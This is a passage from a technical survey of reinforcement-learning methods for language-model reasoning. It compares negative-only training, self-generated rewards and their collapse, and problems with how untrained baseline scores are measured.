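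However, variety isn't valuable in itself. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on eight mathematics problems. They found that Llama's responses remained more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on other problems. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them. When they counted only responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama's were no longer more varied.

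### Harder problems and other models

Negative-only training works least well on problems the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct response. The penalties then push the model away from the responses it wrote without usefully indicating what to write instead.

MATH contains relatively few such problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Tang and colleagues criticized Zhu and colleagues for using a simple training set and few models. They repeated the comparison with three models, using DAPO as the method that trains on all responses. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on correct responses and training only on incorrect ones both raised the training reward, but by less than training on all responses. Training only on incorrect responses matched DAPO's pass@32.

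The other two models did worse:

- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated under either half and improved steadily only with both. Negative-only training did better than positive-only training on the validation problems, though worse on the training problems.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base** learned to guess answers without working through the problem under positive-only training. Its reward first dropped sharply and then recovered. Under negative-only training, the reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text.

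The garbled text is what one would expect if penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens for too long. It also makes one of Tang and colleagues' measures harder to interpret. They counted short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training and found the most under negative-only training. They interpret this as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but garbled text also contains many new word sequences.

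Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates of negative-only training. Weighted-REINFORCE showed no such decline, so even a small reward for correct responses seems to stabilize training. They suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Tang and colleagues used three models, all based on Qwen. Zhu and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025. According to a summary of that version on the site Paper Notes, every method made Llama worse, and training only on incorrect responses did the least damage.

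Penalties can also hurt correct responses that share text with incorrect ones. A wrong solution may contain five good steps before its mistake, and the penalty applies to those steps too. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the probability of correct responses sometimes barely rises during GRPO training, or even falls. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a more severe case in models that learn to use search tools. Successful and failed attempts often contain nearly the same actions, so penalizing the failures can also suppress useful actions and cause training to collapse.

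The effect of penalties also depends on whether the responses come from the current model. Once the current model stops making a mistake, its new responses no longer incur penalties for it. Stored responses from an older version may still contain the mistake, so training can keep penalizing it. Arnal et al. (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that training can safely use both rewards and penalties on new responses, but should rely more on rewards when it uses older ones.

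Groups with no correct response can still be useful for training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes penalizing confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, whereas GRPO would treat them identically. It reports better results than GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with larger gains on harder problems. The method still reinforces correct responses in other groups, so its success on Llama doesn't show that penalties alone would be enough.

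### How heavily to weight mistakes

Most later work trains on both correct and incorrect responses and changes their relative weight. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of correct or incorrect responses by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The course of training depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, and validation results were best when correct responses had half the weight of incorrect ones.

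Halving the positive side is much milder than using the 0.1 weight in Weighted-REINFORCE, and the difference in effect is larger than the fivefold gap between the weights. In a GRPO group, the total upward and downward pushes are equal before weighting, so halving the positive side makes the penalties twice as strong overall. Weighted-REINFORCE starts from raw rewards, so with three correct responses out of eight, the totals are 0.3 up and 5 down, which makes the penalties about 17 times as strong.

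*EAPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in open-ended question answering. The weight on poor responses mainly determined how good the model could become, while the weight on good responses determined how steadily training converged. When the weight on poor responses was 0.2 or less, the run behaved like positive-only training, and the model's answers became shorter and less varied.

Other methods adjust the weights among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. GRPO already gives larger advantages to rare successes and rare failures. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) proves that, to a first approximation, such scaling raises entropy when applied only to correct responses and lowers it when applied only to incorrect ones. The increase fits the three-word example, where rewarding an unlikely word spreads the probabilities out.

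Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct responses and to likely tokens in incorrect ones. Both choices keep entropy high early in training. The extra weight then fades, because they found that keeping it too long can make training collapse.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models learn more from wrong solutions with coherent, plausible reasoning than from obvious failures, and trains a model to write such solutions. In one example, a reward model scored a plausible wrong solution at +3.34, the correct one at +3.21, and an ordinary wrong one at −3.13.

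Penalizing incorrect responses also helps methods that otherwise train only on correct ones. *NFT* extends supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers to learn from its incorrect answers too, which improved 7B and 32B models in mathematics.

### Checkers that can only find mistakes

Negative-only training may be most useful where it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. For example, a program that fails a test contains a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) checked programs that Qwen3-4B wrote for three programming benchmarks. Every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% to 65% of those that passed.

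NOPO penalizes only failed responses. It multiplies the penalties by the share of the group that passed, so if four of 16 responses pass, each of the other 12 gets a quarter of the usual penalty. If none pass, the group has no effect. The penalty also weakens once a response has become less likely than it was under the original model.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on two programming benchmarks.

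| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

With 512 attempts, NOPO solved many more problems than the untrained model, while GRPO solved slightly fewer. This result is better evidence of wider ability than pass@256 on AIME because a random guess is very unlikely to be a working program.

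On single attempts, however, NOPO recovered only 15% of GRPO's gain on CodeContests, and it slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench. Zhu and colleagues found a ratio of 95% on MATH. GRPO had the advantage even though some of its rewards went to faulty programs. The studies differ in model, task and method, so there is no single explanation for the gap, but the high ratio on MATH doesn't apply to every task.

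GRPO's gains may also have been narrow. After training on CodeContests, the GRPO model averaged 23.3% on three other programming benchmarks with 16 attempts per problem, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model and 29.5% for NOPO. Xu and colleagues interpret this as GRPO overfitting to CodeContests. They don't give single-attempt scores on the other three benchmarks, so we can't tell whether GRPO's 12-point gain carried over to them.

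In the mathematics experiments, the model's own search for errors replaced the answer key. When Qwen3-4B reported an error in one of its solutions to olympiad problems, the solution was wrong 96% of the time, but the model found errors in only about one in eight of its wrong solutions. NOPO raised its pass@16 by 1.6 points, from 73.8% to 75.3%. For the 8B model, which found errors in fewer than one in ten of its wrong solutions, NOPO raised pass@16 by 2.2 points and GRPO raised it by 2.6. Penalties can work without a complete answer key, but they can't correct mistakes the checker misses.

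## Why self-generated rewards help at first and then fail

Rewards for agreement, self-certainty and low entropy all come from the model's own output. In runs that use them, accuracy often rises about as fast as with the correctness reward, then stalls or collapses. He et al. attribute both the rise and the failure to sharpening, in which training makes the model more certain of the answer it already preferred on each problem. This helps where that answer was right and hurts where it was wrong. Wilson et al. think it is a mistake to focus on single problems, because each update combines hundreds of them. They think wrong labels do little harm because their effects mostly cancel.

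### Sharpening on one problem

Suppose a response gives the majority answer with probability p, and training maximizes the majority-vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The best solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new probability of the majority answer is:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

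In the earlier example of a majority vote, seven of 16 responses gave the same wrong answer, so p starts at about 0.44. With β = 1, p rises to about 0.68, then 0.85, then 0.94. The share of the right answer, which five responses gave, falls from 0.31 to 0.18 and then to 0.08.

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. The convergence is geometric. Near the end, each full round with β = 1 cuts the remaining probability of other answers by a factor of about 2.7. The final model gives only the answer that won the first vote, and the responses that reach this answer have the same relative probabilities as before training.

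Real updates go only part of the way to p′, and most of the study's experiments had no KL penalty. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues tested this by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer stayed the same in all four runs, and its share of responses rose from 7–15% to about 99%. But training on one problem can't show what happens when updates from other problems also affect the answer, and their ordinary runs used only eight responses per vote.

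### The rise and fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 DAPO problems in separate runs with the majority-vote reward and the correctness reward. Early on, the majority-vote run matched or beat the correctness run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, and that reward agreed with the correctness reward less and less often.

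Tuning changed when the model collapsed but rarely prevented it. Even with the most stable settings found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates made the model collapse within 20 steps, because most of those updates used responses and rewards from an earlier version of the model.

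Taking more votes also made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the training data with eight or fewer. Wrong labels alone would not explain this, since 32 votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably than eight and so should have been safer. He and colleagues suggest that a larger sample strengthens the push towards the majority answer, so the model sharpens faster.

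They also compared five rewards on the same model and found three kinds of failure:

| Reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Repetitive text |

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. The two entropy rewards were averaged over the response, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used sums, so padding with easily predicted tokens raised them. All five rewards favor concentrated output, but which output the model concentrates on depends on the reward's formula.

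The study's general proof sketch requires more probable responses to earn higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't meet this condition, because an unlikely response can also pass through very uneven next-token distributions and so earn a high reward. He et al. leave self-certainty for separate analysis.

### Training on one problem at a time

To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of the model on each for 100 passes, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its greedy answer was correct. The greedy answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two runs that improved, the most highly rewarded response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong.

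Sharpening predicts the results so far, but the next experiment is harder to explain. In it, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the most highly rewarded response was mostly wrong and trained on each one separately. The model grew more confident in its mistakes, yet it learned to answer two other problems correctly. These were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so it may already have been close to answering them correctly.

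A larger version of the experiment avoids this weakness. It used 32 DAPO problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority label was still wrong on every training problem, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had gone up.

He and colleagues explain the result as sharpening that carries over to other problems and helps wherever the model's confidence is well placed. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to finish its solutions and box its answers, which training rewards whether the label is right or wrong. They didn't run a format-reward control, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

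### Results that the theorem rules out

Under the theorem, a fully trained model could only match its initial majority votes. TTRL scored higher than those votes on MATH-500, and other runs ended up well below them.

He and colleagues report a similar lead over a vote among many more responses. Before TTRL, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B among 1,024 responses was right on 50.8% of the test problems. Afterwards, the model was right on 68.1% of single attempts. For the 1.5B model, the figures are 37.3% and 48.9%. (They label the test AIME 2024, but 48.9% is the score on AMC that the three-test average for TTRL quoted earlier implies.)

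They conclude that the trained model can solve a wider range of problems. Many majority answers did change from wrong to right, which the theorem rules out. But those right answers weren't necessarily new, since they may already have been minority answers before training.

The fall below the first votes appears in what He and colleagues call the Model Collapse Step, the step at which the majority-vote reward agrees with the correctness reward on fewer than 1% of responses. Suppose the first votes are right on a third of the problems. If training only sharpened the model, it would end up giving those right answers every time, and the two rewards would agree on at least a third of responses. Agreement below 1% therefore means that the model has lost right answers it used to give most often, which sharpening alone can't cause.

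The measure may still be useful for choosing which model to train. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with the correctness reward. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full correctness runs.

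Measuring agreement with the correctness reward requires reference answers, although the training does not, and He et al. say the measure needs none. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models fall into two groups, and separating two groups is easier than ranking seven models. Three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. In both the Qwen3 and OctoThinker families, the larger model collapsed sooner, which fits poorly with the idea that late collapse marks a model with more to gain.

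### How errors can cancel

Wilson and colleagues start from the fact that all problems share the same parameters. They found that at batch sizes of 64 to 128, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch caused the rest. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors add up.

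They compare the majority-vote update with the update that the correctness reward would have produced from the same responses:

majority-vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × correctness update + misdirection

Shrinkage makes the step smaller in the direction of the correctness update, much as a lower learning rate would. Misdirection is the part of the step perpendicular to the correctness update, and only this part changes the step's direction.

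A hundred steps in the same direction cover a distance of 100, while a hundred steps in unrelated directions cover only about 10. The gradients from a correctness reward have something in common across problems, so they add up like steps in the same direction. If the errors from wrong labels have nothing in common, they fall behind as the batch grows. The size of the misdirection relative to the correctness update, R, follows from this:

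R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong label, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a correctness gradient. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well errors and correctness gradients, respectively, align across problems.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors and gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated across problems, R is 0.71 for a single problem and 0.29 for a batch of 256, and it approaches zero as the batch grows. If the errors align with each other as closely as the correctness gradients do, R is 0.54 for a batch of 256 and never drops below 0.5, however large the batch.

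On Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment ρ_g was 0.022 for problems where the majority answer was right. It was 0.0004 or less where the majority answer was wrong, about the same as for a random reward. The first training batch had 76 problems with a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

Flipping marks at random is the extreme case of unrelated errors. If each mark flips with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correctness update, which agrees with the quantity J in the survey by Gupta and Joshi. Randomly flipping 20% of the marks therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size but doesn't change its direction.

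### Measuring the direction

A raw comparison would understate how similar two rewards are. Even two correctness updates computed from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction), because most of a gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues correct for this by splitting the problems into two halves:

corrected cosine = X / √(Y × Z)

X compares the majority-vote update on one half with the correctness update on the other. Y compares the two halves under the correctness reward, and Z does the same under the majority-vote reward. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the ratio X/√(Y × Z) is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), which is almost exactly 1. The ratio for the majority-vote reward was also about 1 on the other four models, two Qwen and two Llama.

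The table compares several rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Marks that differ from correctness | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correctness, with marks flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correctness, with marks flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correctness, with more marks flipped by that rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
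| Self-certainty, controlled for length | | 0.969 |
| Response length | | −0.415 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct responses as incorrect and the shortest incorrect ones as correct. This favored short responses on every problem, so the errors added up across problems. The shared rule nearly eliminated the direction, although the same number of random flips left it intact.

Self-certainty also favors the same kind of response on every problem. With length controlled for, its corrected cosine was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Without that control, it was 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which Zhao and colleagues' first self-certainty recipe failed.

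These cosines leave out every problem where the responses were all right or all wrong, since the correctness reward gives no update there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, that removes 92 of 256 problems. When all the responses are wrong, the majority-vote reward can still push the model towards one of the wrong answers. Including all 256 problems barely changed the corrected cosine, but it raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the correctness update.

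The cosine also doesn't show what the shared direction consists of. Both rewards push the model to finish and box its answer, so some of the shared direction must come from that. Wilson and colleagues didn't measure the direction of a format reward. That measurement would have shown how much of the agreement comes from finishing and boxing the answer.

### Similar updates, different results

Cancellation explains how training can correct wrong majority answers, which sharpening can't. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps with the majority-vote reward, 13 of those 66 (20%) were right, compared with 7% when Wilson and colleagues took a fresh sample of responses. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training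 on other problems.

The two runs were nearly level on single attempts, but the correctness reward improved the model's majority answers much more. Over all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with the majority-vote reward and to 0.845 with the correctness reward, so the majority answer became right on about 13 and 49 more problems, respectively. The majority-vote run mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, which fits the sharpening account, while the correctness run changed the usual answer much more often.

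Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't raise maj@64 on the hardest problems at step 10, so the gap is probably not due to noise that more averaging would remove. They also checked whether small errors accumulate over time. Between steps 3 and 11, errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correctness updates. The summed error grew slightly faster than a random walk but more slowly than the summed correctness signal. If that continued, the error would shrink relative to the signal, so cancellation gives no reason to expect a collapse. However, the runs lasted only 26 steps, and they don't analyze the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15 in the majority-vote run.

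Longer runs with deliberately wrong labels suggest that the error rate eventually matters. Rahman and colleagues replaced some reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% did little harm in most settings. Replacing 70% did little harm to Qwen's results on mathematics and science, but Llama's results and Qwen's results on graph problems were already worse at 50%.

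Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment of this kind, in which the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%, averaged over five mathematics tests. Perfect cancellation would have produced no loss at the lower rates. But the loss was only 9.8 points even when every label was wrong, which suggests that much of the usual gain doesn't depend on the labels.

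### Where each explanation works

The two accounts describe different conditions, so they conflict less than they seem to. With one training problem, nothing cancels an error and the model sharpens, but with hundreds of varied problems, the combined update can correct a wrong majority answer on any one of them.

| Observation | Sharpening | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| A single-problem run rarely changes the answer | Explains it | Consistent with it |
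| The majority-vote run adds little to maj@64 | Explains it | Doesn't explain it |
| The trained model does better than its first votes | Rules it out | Explains it |
| Wrong majorities on unseen problems become right | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
| Small training sets are stable and large ones collapse | Doesn't explain it | Suggests the opposite |
| The collapsed model gives one answer to every problem | Rules it out | Doesn't explain it |

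The clearest test is the effect of training-set size. In He and colleagues' runs on sets of different sizes, described earlier, the run that visited its 32 problems 600 times was stable, while runs with 512 or more problems collapsed. This conflicts with the expectation of Wilson and colleagues, who predict trouble when a model revisits the same problems until errors accumulate, and who recommend fresh and varied problems.

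He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems causes local overfitting, which leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from the original, and the model trained on 512 problems had a divergence about twice as large. This fits their suggestion but doesn't explain why the 512-problem run failed instead of learning more.

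### How one answer takes over

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism that uses parts of both accounts. In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is:

z_i = u_i + λv

Each problem i has its own term u_i, and all the problems share the term v, which might represent a general preference for answering 1. The coupling strength is λ.

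At the start, the model leans towards one answer on half of the problems and the other answer on the rest, so their effects on v cancel. Sampling noise soon creates a small imbalance, which shifts the model slightly towards the same answer on every problem and makes the next round of votes a little more unbalanced. With three votes per problem, the imbalance grows as long as the model gives each answer between 21% and 79% of the time. Meanwhile, the model is settling on an answer to each problem, and once it has settled, the shared shift affects that problem less.

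The number of problems determines which process wins. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives a contribution from every batch. A larger set therefore takes longer to sharpen and gives the shared preference more time to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance and a is the model's initial confidence. F(a) is the average push that a problem's votes give its leading answer, and F* is the size of that push at the edge of the undecided range.

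In simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems. With more problems than that, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level for two answers. The threshold is close to He and colleagues' 512 only by coincidence, since other values of λ gave thresholds from 60 to 5,750.

Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built without any shared direction never collapsed, but it did once Ding added a strong enough one back. But the theory's forecasts, based on the network before training, were right only about 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

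Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that as a model's accuracy collapsed under a majority-vote reward, it gave fewer different answers in each batch, until it gave the same answer across whole batches. The model's probabilities had changed much more on the tokens of the final answer than on those of the reasoning.

They then kept a vote-based reward but blocked updates to the tokens inside the box. Training stayed stable for ten passes through the MATH problems, and collapsed again when they removed the block. Allowing a quarter of the usual update to those tokens was safe, but allowing half led to a gradual decline, and three quarters led to a rapid collapse.

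The full method also rewards format, gives partial credit for less common answers and collects extra votes by having the model compare pairs of solutions. Its average score over nine tests came within 0.7 points of the correctness reward's on all three models that Ye and colleagues trained. On AIME 2024, though, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.2% with the full method and 18.3% with the correctness reward.

The block is good evidence that collapse under majority voting happens through a shortcut to the answer itself. The accompanying proof shows that training can't leave a state in which the model always gives one answer, and that training tends to return to this state from nearby. It doesn't show that every run must reach that state, so it doesn't justify describing collapse as inevitable.

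Ding's theory predicts that taking more votes per problem makes a model slightly safer, but He and colleagues found that it made collapse happen sooner. Neither the theory nor the block on answer tokens covers confidence rewards, which can fail through repetition without any single answer becoming dominant.

He and colleagues also tried a reward that relies on the model but not on its preferred answer. On the Countdown number game, the model checked whether each of its own solutions used the given numbers correctly and reached the target. Accuracy kept improving with this reward and ended higher than with trajectory-level entropy. Agreement between the model's judgments and the true results dipped around step 200, then recovered to above 50%. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. He and colleagues class this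 as an external reward, although the model itself is the checker. The reward seems to have helped because checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one.

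## Understated starting scores

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5% on MATH-500 in the study by Lv and colleagues and 41.6% on the same 500 problems in the study by Shao and colleagues. Using a standardised procedure, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 64.6% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

The size of the gain depends on which of these scores is the starting point. With the correctness reward, Lv's model peaked at 75.85%, which is a gain of 71 points from 5%, 34 points from 41.6%, or 11 points from 64.6%.

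A low starting score also inflates the gain ratio. The model that Lv and colleagues rewarded for stock phrases peaked 5.6 points below the correctness-rewarded one. That gap is 8% of a 71-point gain, which gives the 92% ratio reported earlier. With a higher starting score and a gain of only 11 points, the same gap would be about half the gain, and the ratio would be about 50%.

Many of the studies discussed so far used the same few models, and their starting scores on MATH-500 vary widely:

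| Study | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | about 5 | | |
| Shao and colleagues | 41.6 | 49.4 | 36.2 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | | 43.8 | |
| Zuo and colleagues | 60.5 | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| Gao and colleagues | 59.8 | 53.0 | |
| Zhao and colleagues | 63.6 | | |
| *No Free Lunch* | | | 53.2 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.6 | 64.3 | 51.7 |

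In Zuo's results, the general-purpose 7B model scores 14 points higher than the version trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. This gap probably doesn't reflect how much mathematics the two models can do.

### Why one model gets several scores

A capable model can score close to zero if the checker can't extract its answers. If Qwen2.5-7B can solve about 65% of the problems, a score of 5% means the checker accepted only about one in 13 of its right answers. Lv and colleagues took answers only from the box, which may be the main reason for their low figure.

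The prompt affects both the format and the reasoning. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B only the problem. Other researchers ask for a boxed answer, wrap the problem in the model's chat template, or add a few solved examples before it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their chat template. They also note that base models like Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template.

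Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In the experiments of Xin and colleagues, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 11 points higher with some randomness than with none. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 on nine reasoning models, accuracy changed by up to 15 points and was usually highest at the higher temperatures.

A length limit cuts off any response that hasn't reached an answer yet. This lowers scores for base models that ramble as well as for long solutions to hard problems.

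Each of these settings matters more because it affects the trained and untrained models unequally. When researchers test both models under the conditions they used in training, only the trained model has practiced under those conditions, for hundreds of steps.

### Chance on small tests

A model's score changes from run to run even when every setting is fixed, because its responses are sampled randomly. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and by up to 13 points on their 40-problem AMC test.

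They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. In their own results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. SimpleRL-Zoo, which other researchers had trained from it, averaged 22.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2. In a comparison of single runs, the starting model would score higher more than a third of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise, but every run uses the same 30 problems, so the average can't show how either model would do on a different set.

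Hardware and software also affect scores. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching between two public evaluation programs changed one model's score by 4.5 points and left another's unchanged.

Trained models' scores can also be too high. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran published models under matched conditions and found that reported AIME 2024 scores were 7.9 points too high for one model and 6.1 for another. They partly blame averaging over 64 attempts, but averaging doesn't change the expected score at the same settings, so the gaps must have another cause, such as a different temperature or an unlucky single run. They object more convincingly that some studies allow the trained model many attempts per problem and the base model only a few.

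### Seven papers with questionable baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a critique of seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's starting scores with those in Qwen's official releases or in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-wrote. They concluded that most of the papers significantly understated the starting score, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly.

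Some of the official scores come from prompts with solved examples, but the papers mostly used none. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that training which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

Earlier sections mention six of the seven papers. The seventh, VeriFree, doesn't use a substitute reward, because it trains a model to assign a high probability to the reference answer. For four of the other six, the gains on MATH-500 can be recalculated from Hochlehnert's figures. The table below keeps each paper's trained scores and replaces its starting score.

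| Study, model and reward | Trained score | Reported gain | Gain from standardised start | Reported ratio | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shao, Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (49.4, now 64.3) | | | | | |
| Correctness | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 | | |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 | 93% | 86% |
| Incorrect label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 | 83% | 65% |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 | 74% | 46% |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 | 47% | below 0 |
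| **Wang, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** (36.0, now 51.7) | | | | | |
| Correctness | 73.6 | +37.6 | +21.9 | | |
| Format | 65.0 | +29.0 | +13.3 | 77% | 61% |
| **Agarwal, Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (43.8, now 64.3) | | | | | |
| Correctness (RLOO) | 73.0 | +29.2 | +8.7 | | |
| Token-level entropy | 70.8 | +27.0 | +6.5 | 92% | 75% |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | +23.4 | +2.9 | 80% | 33% |
| **Zhao, Qwen2.5-7B** (63.6, now 64.6) | | | | | |
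| Correctness | 75.0 | +11.4 | +10.4 | | |
| Self-certainty | 75.0 | +11.4 | +10.4 | 100% | 100% |

The low starting scores made the weakest substitutes look much better than they were. At step 150 of Shao's format run, the model was about seven points better than the untrained model in Hochlehnert's tests, but it then declined and finished no better.

The 1.5B figures are less certain because Hochlehnert's three runs of that untrained model had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Wang's format ratio would be 48% if the starting score were one standard deviation higher, and 69% if it were one standard deviation lower.

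The main weakness of this calculation, and of the critique, is that the old and new scores come from different tests. Chandak and colleagues didn't rerun the trained models. If a better test also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the gains would be as large as originally reported.

This seems unlikely for the correctness reward. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with checked answers. The models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues measured for their own. A better test might raise the score of a model trained with a format or random reward by more. Shao and colleagues have released trained models, so this could be checked.

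The criticisms of the remaining papers are harder to assess. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a digest of the critique, attributes the apparent GSM8K gains from RENT, the entropy method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, to the untrained model's failure to follow that test's answer format. This can't apply to the RENT results given earlier, where the Qwen models started at 74.5% or higher on GSM8K and gained about a point at most. The MATH-500 starting scores in those results are also credible, since the three models that Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested started within a point of the standardised scores.

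The digest reports only that the starting scores in the majority-vote study by Shafayat and colleagues were much too low. Their majority-vote run on DAPO peaked at about double its starting score, so a higher starting score would reduce both the gain and the ratio of peak to starting score.

### A prompt of placeholder text

Shao and colleagues tested how the prompt affects Qwen2.5-Math-7B in an appendix to their June 2025 paper. They tried the model's official prompt, the prompts used by SimpleRL-Zoo and by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and a short prompt that introduces the question with "Math Problem:". They also tried putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as placeholder text, before the question.

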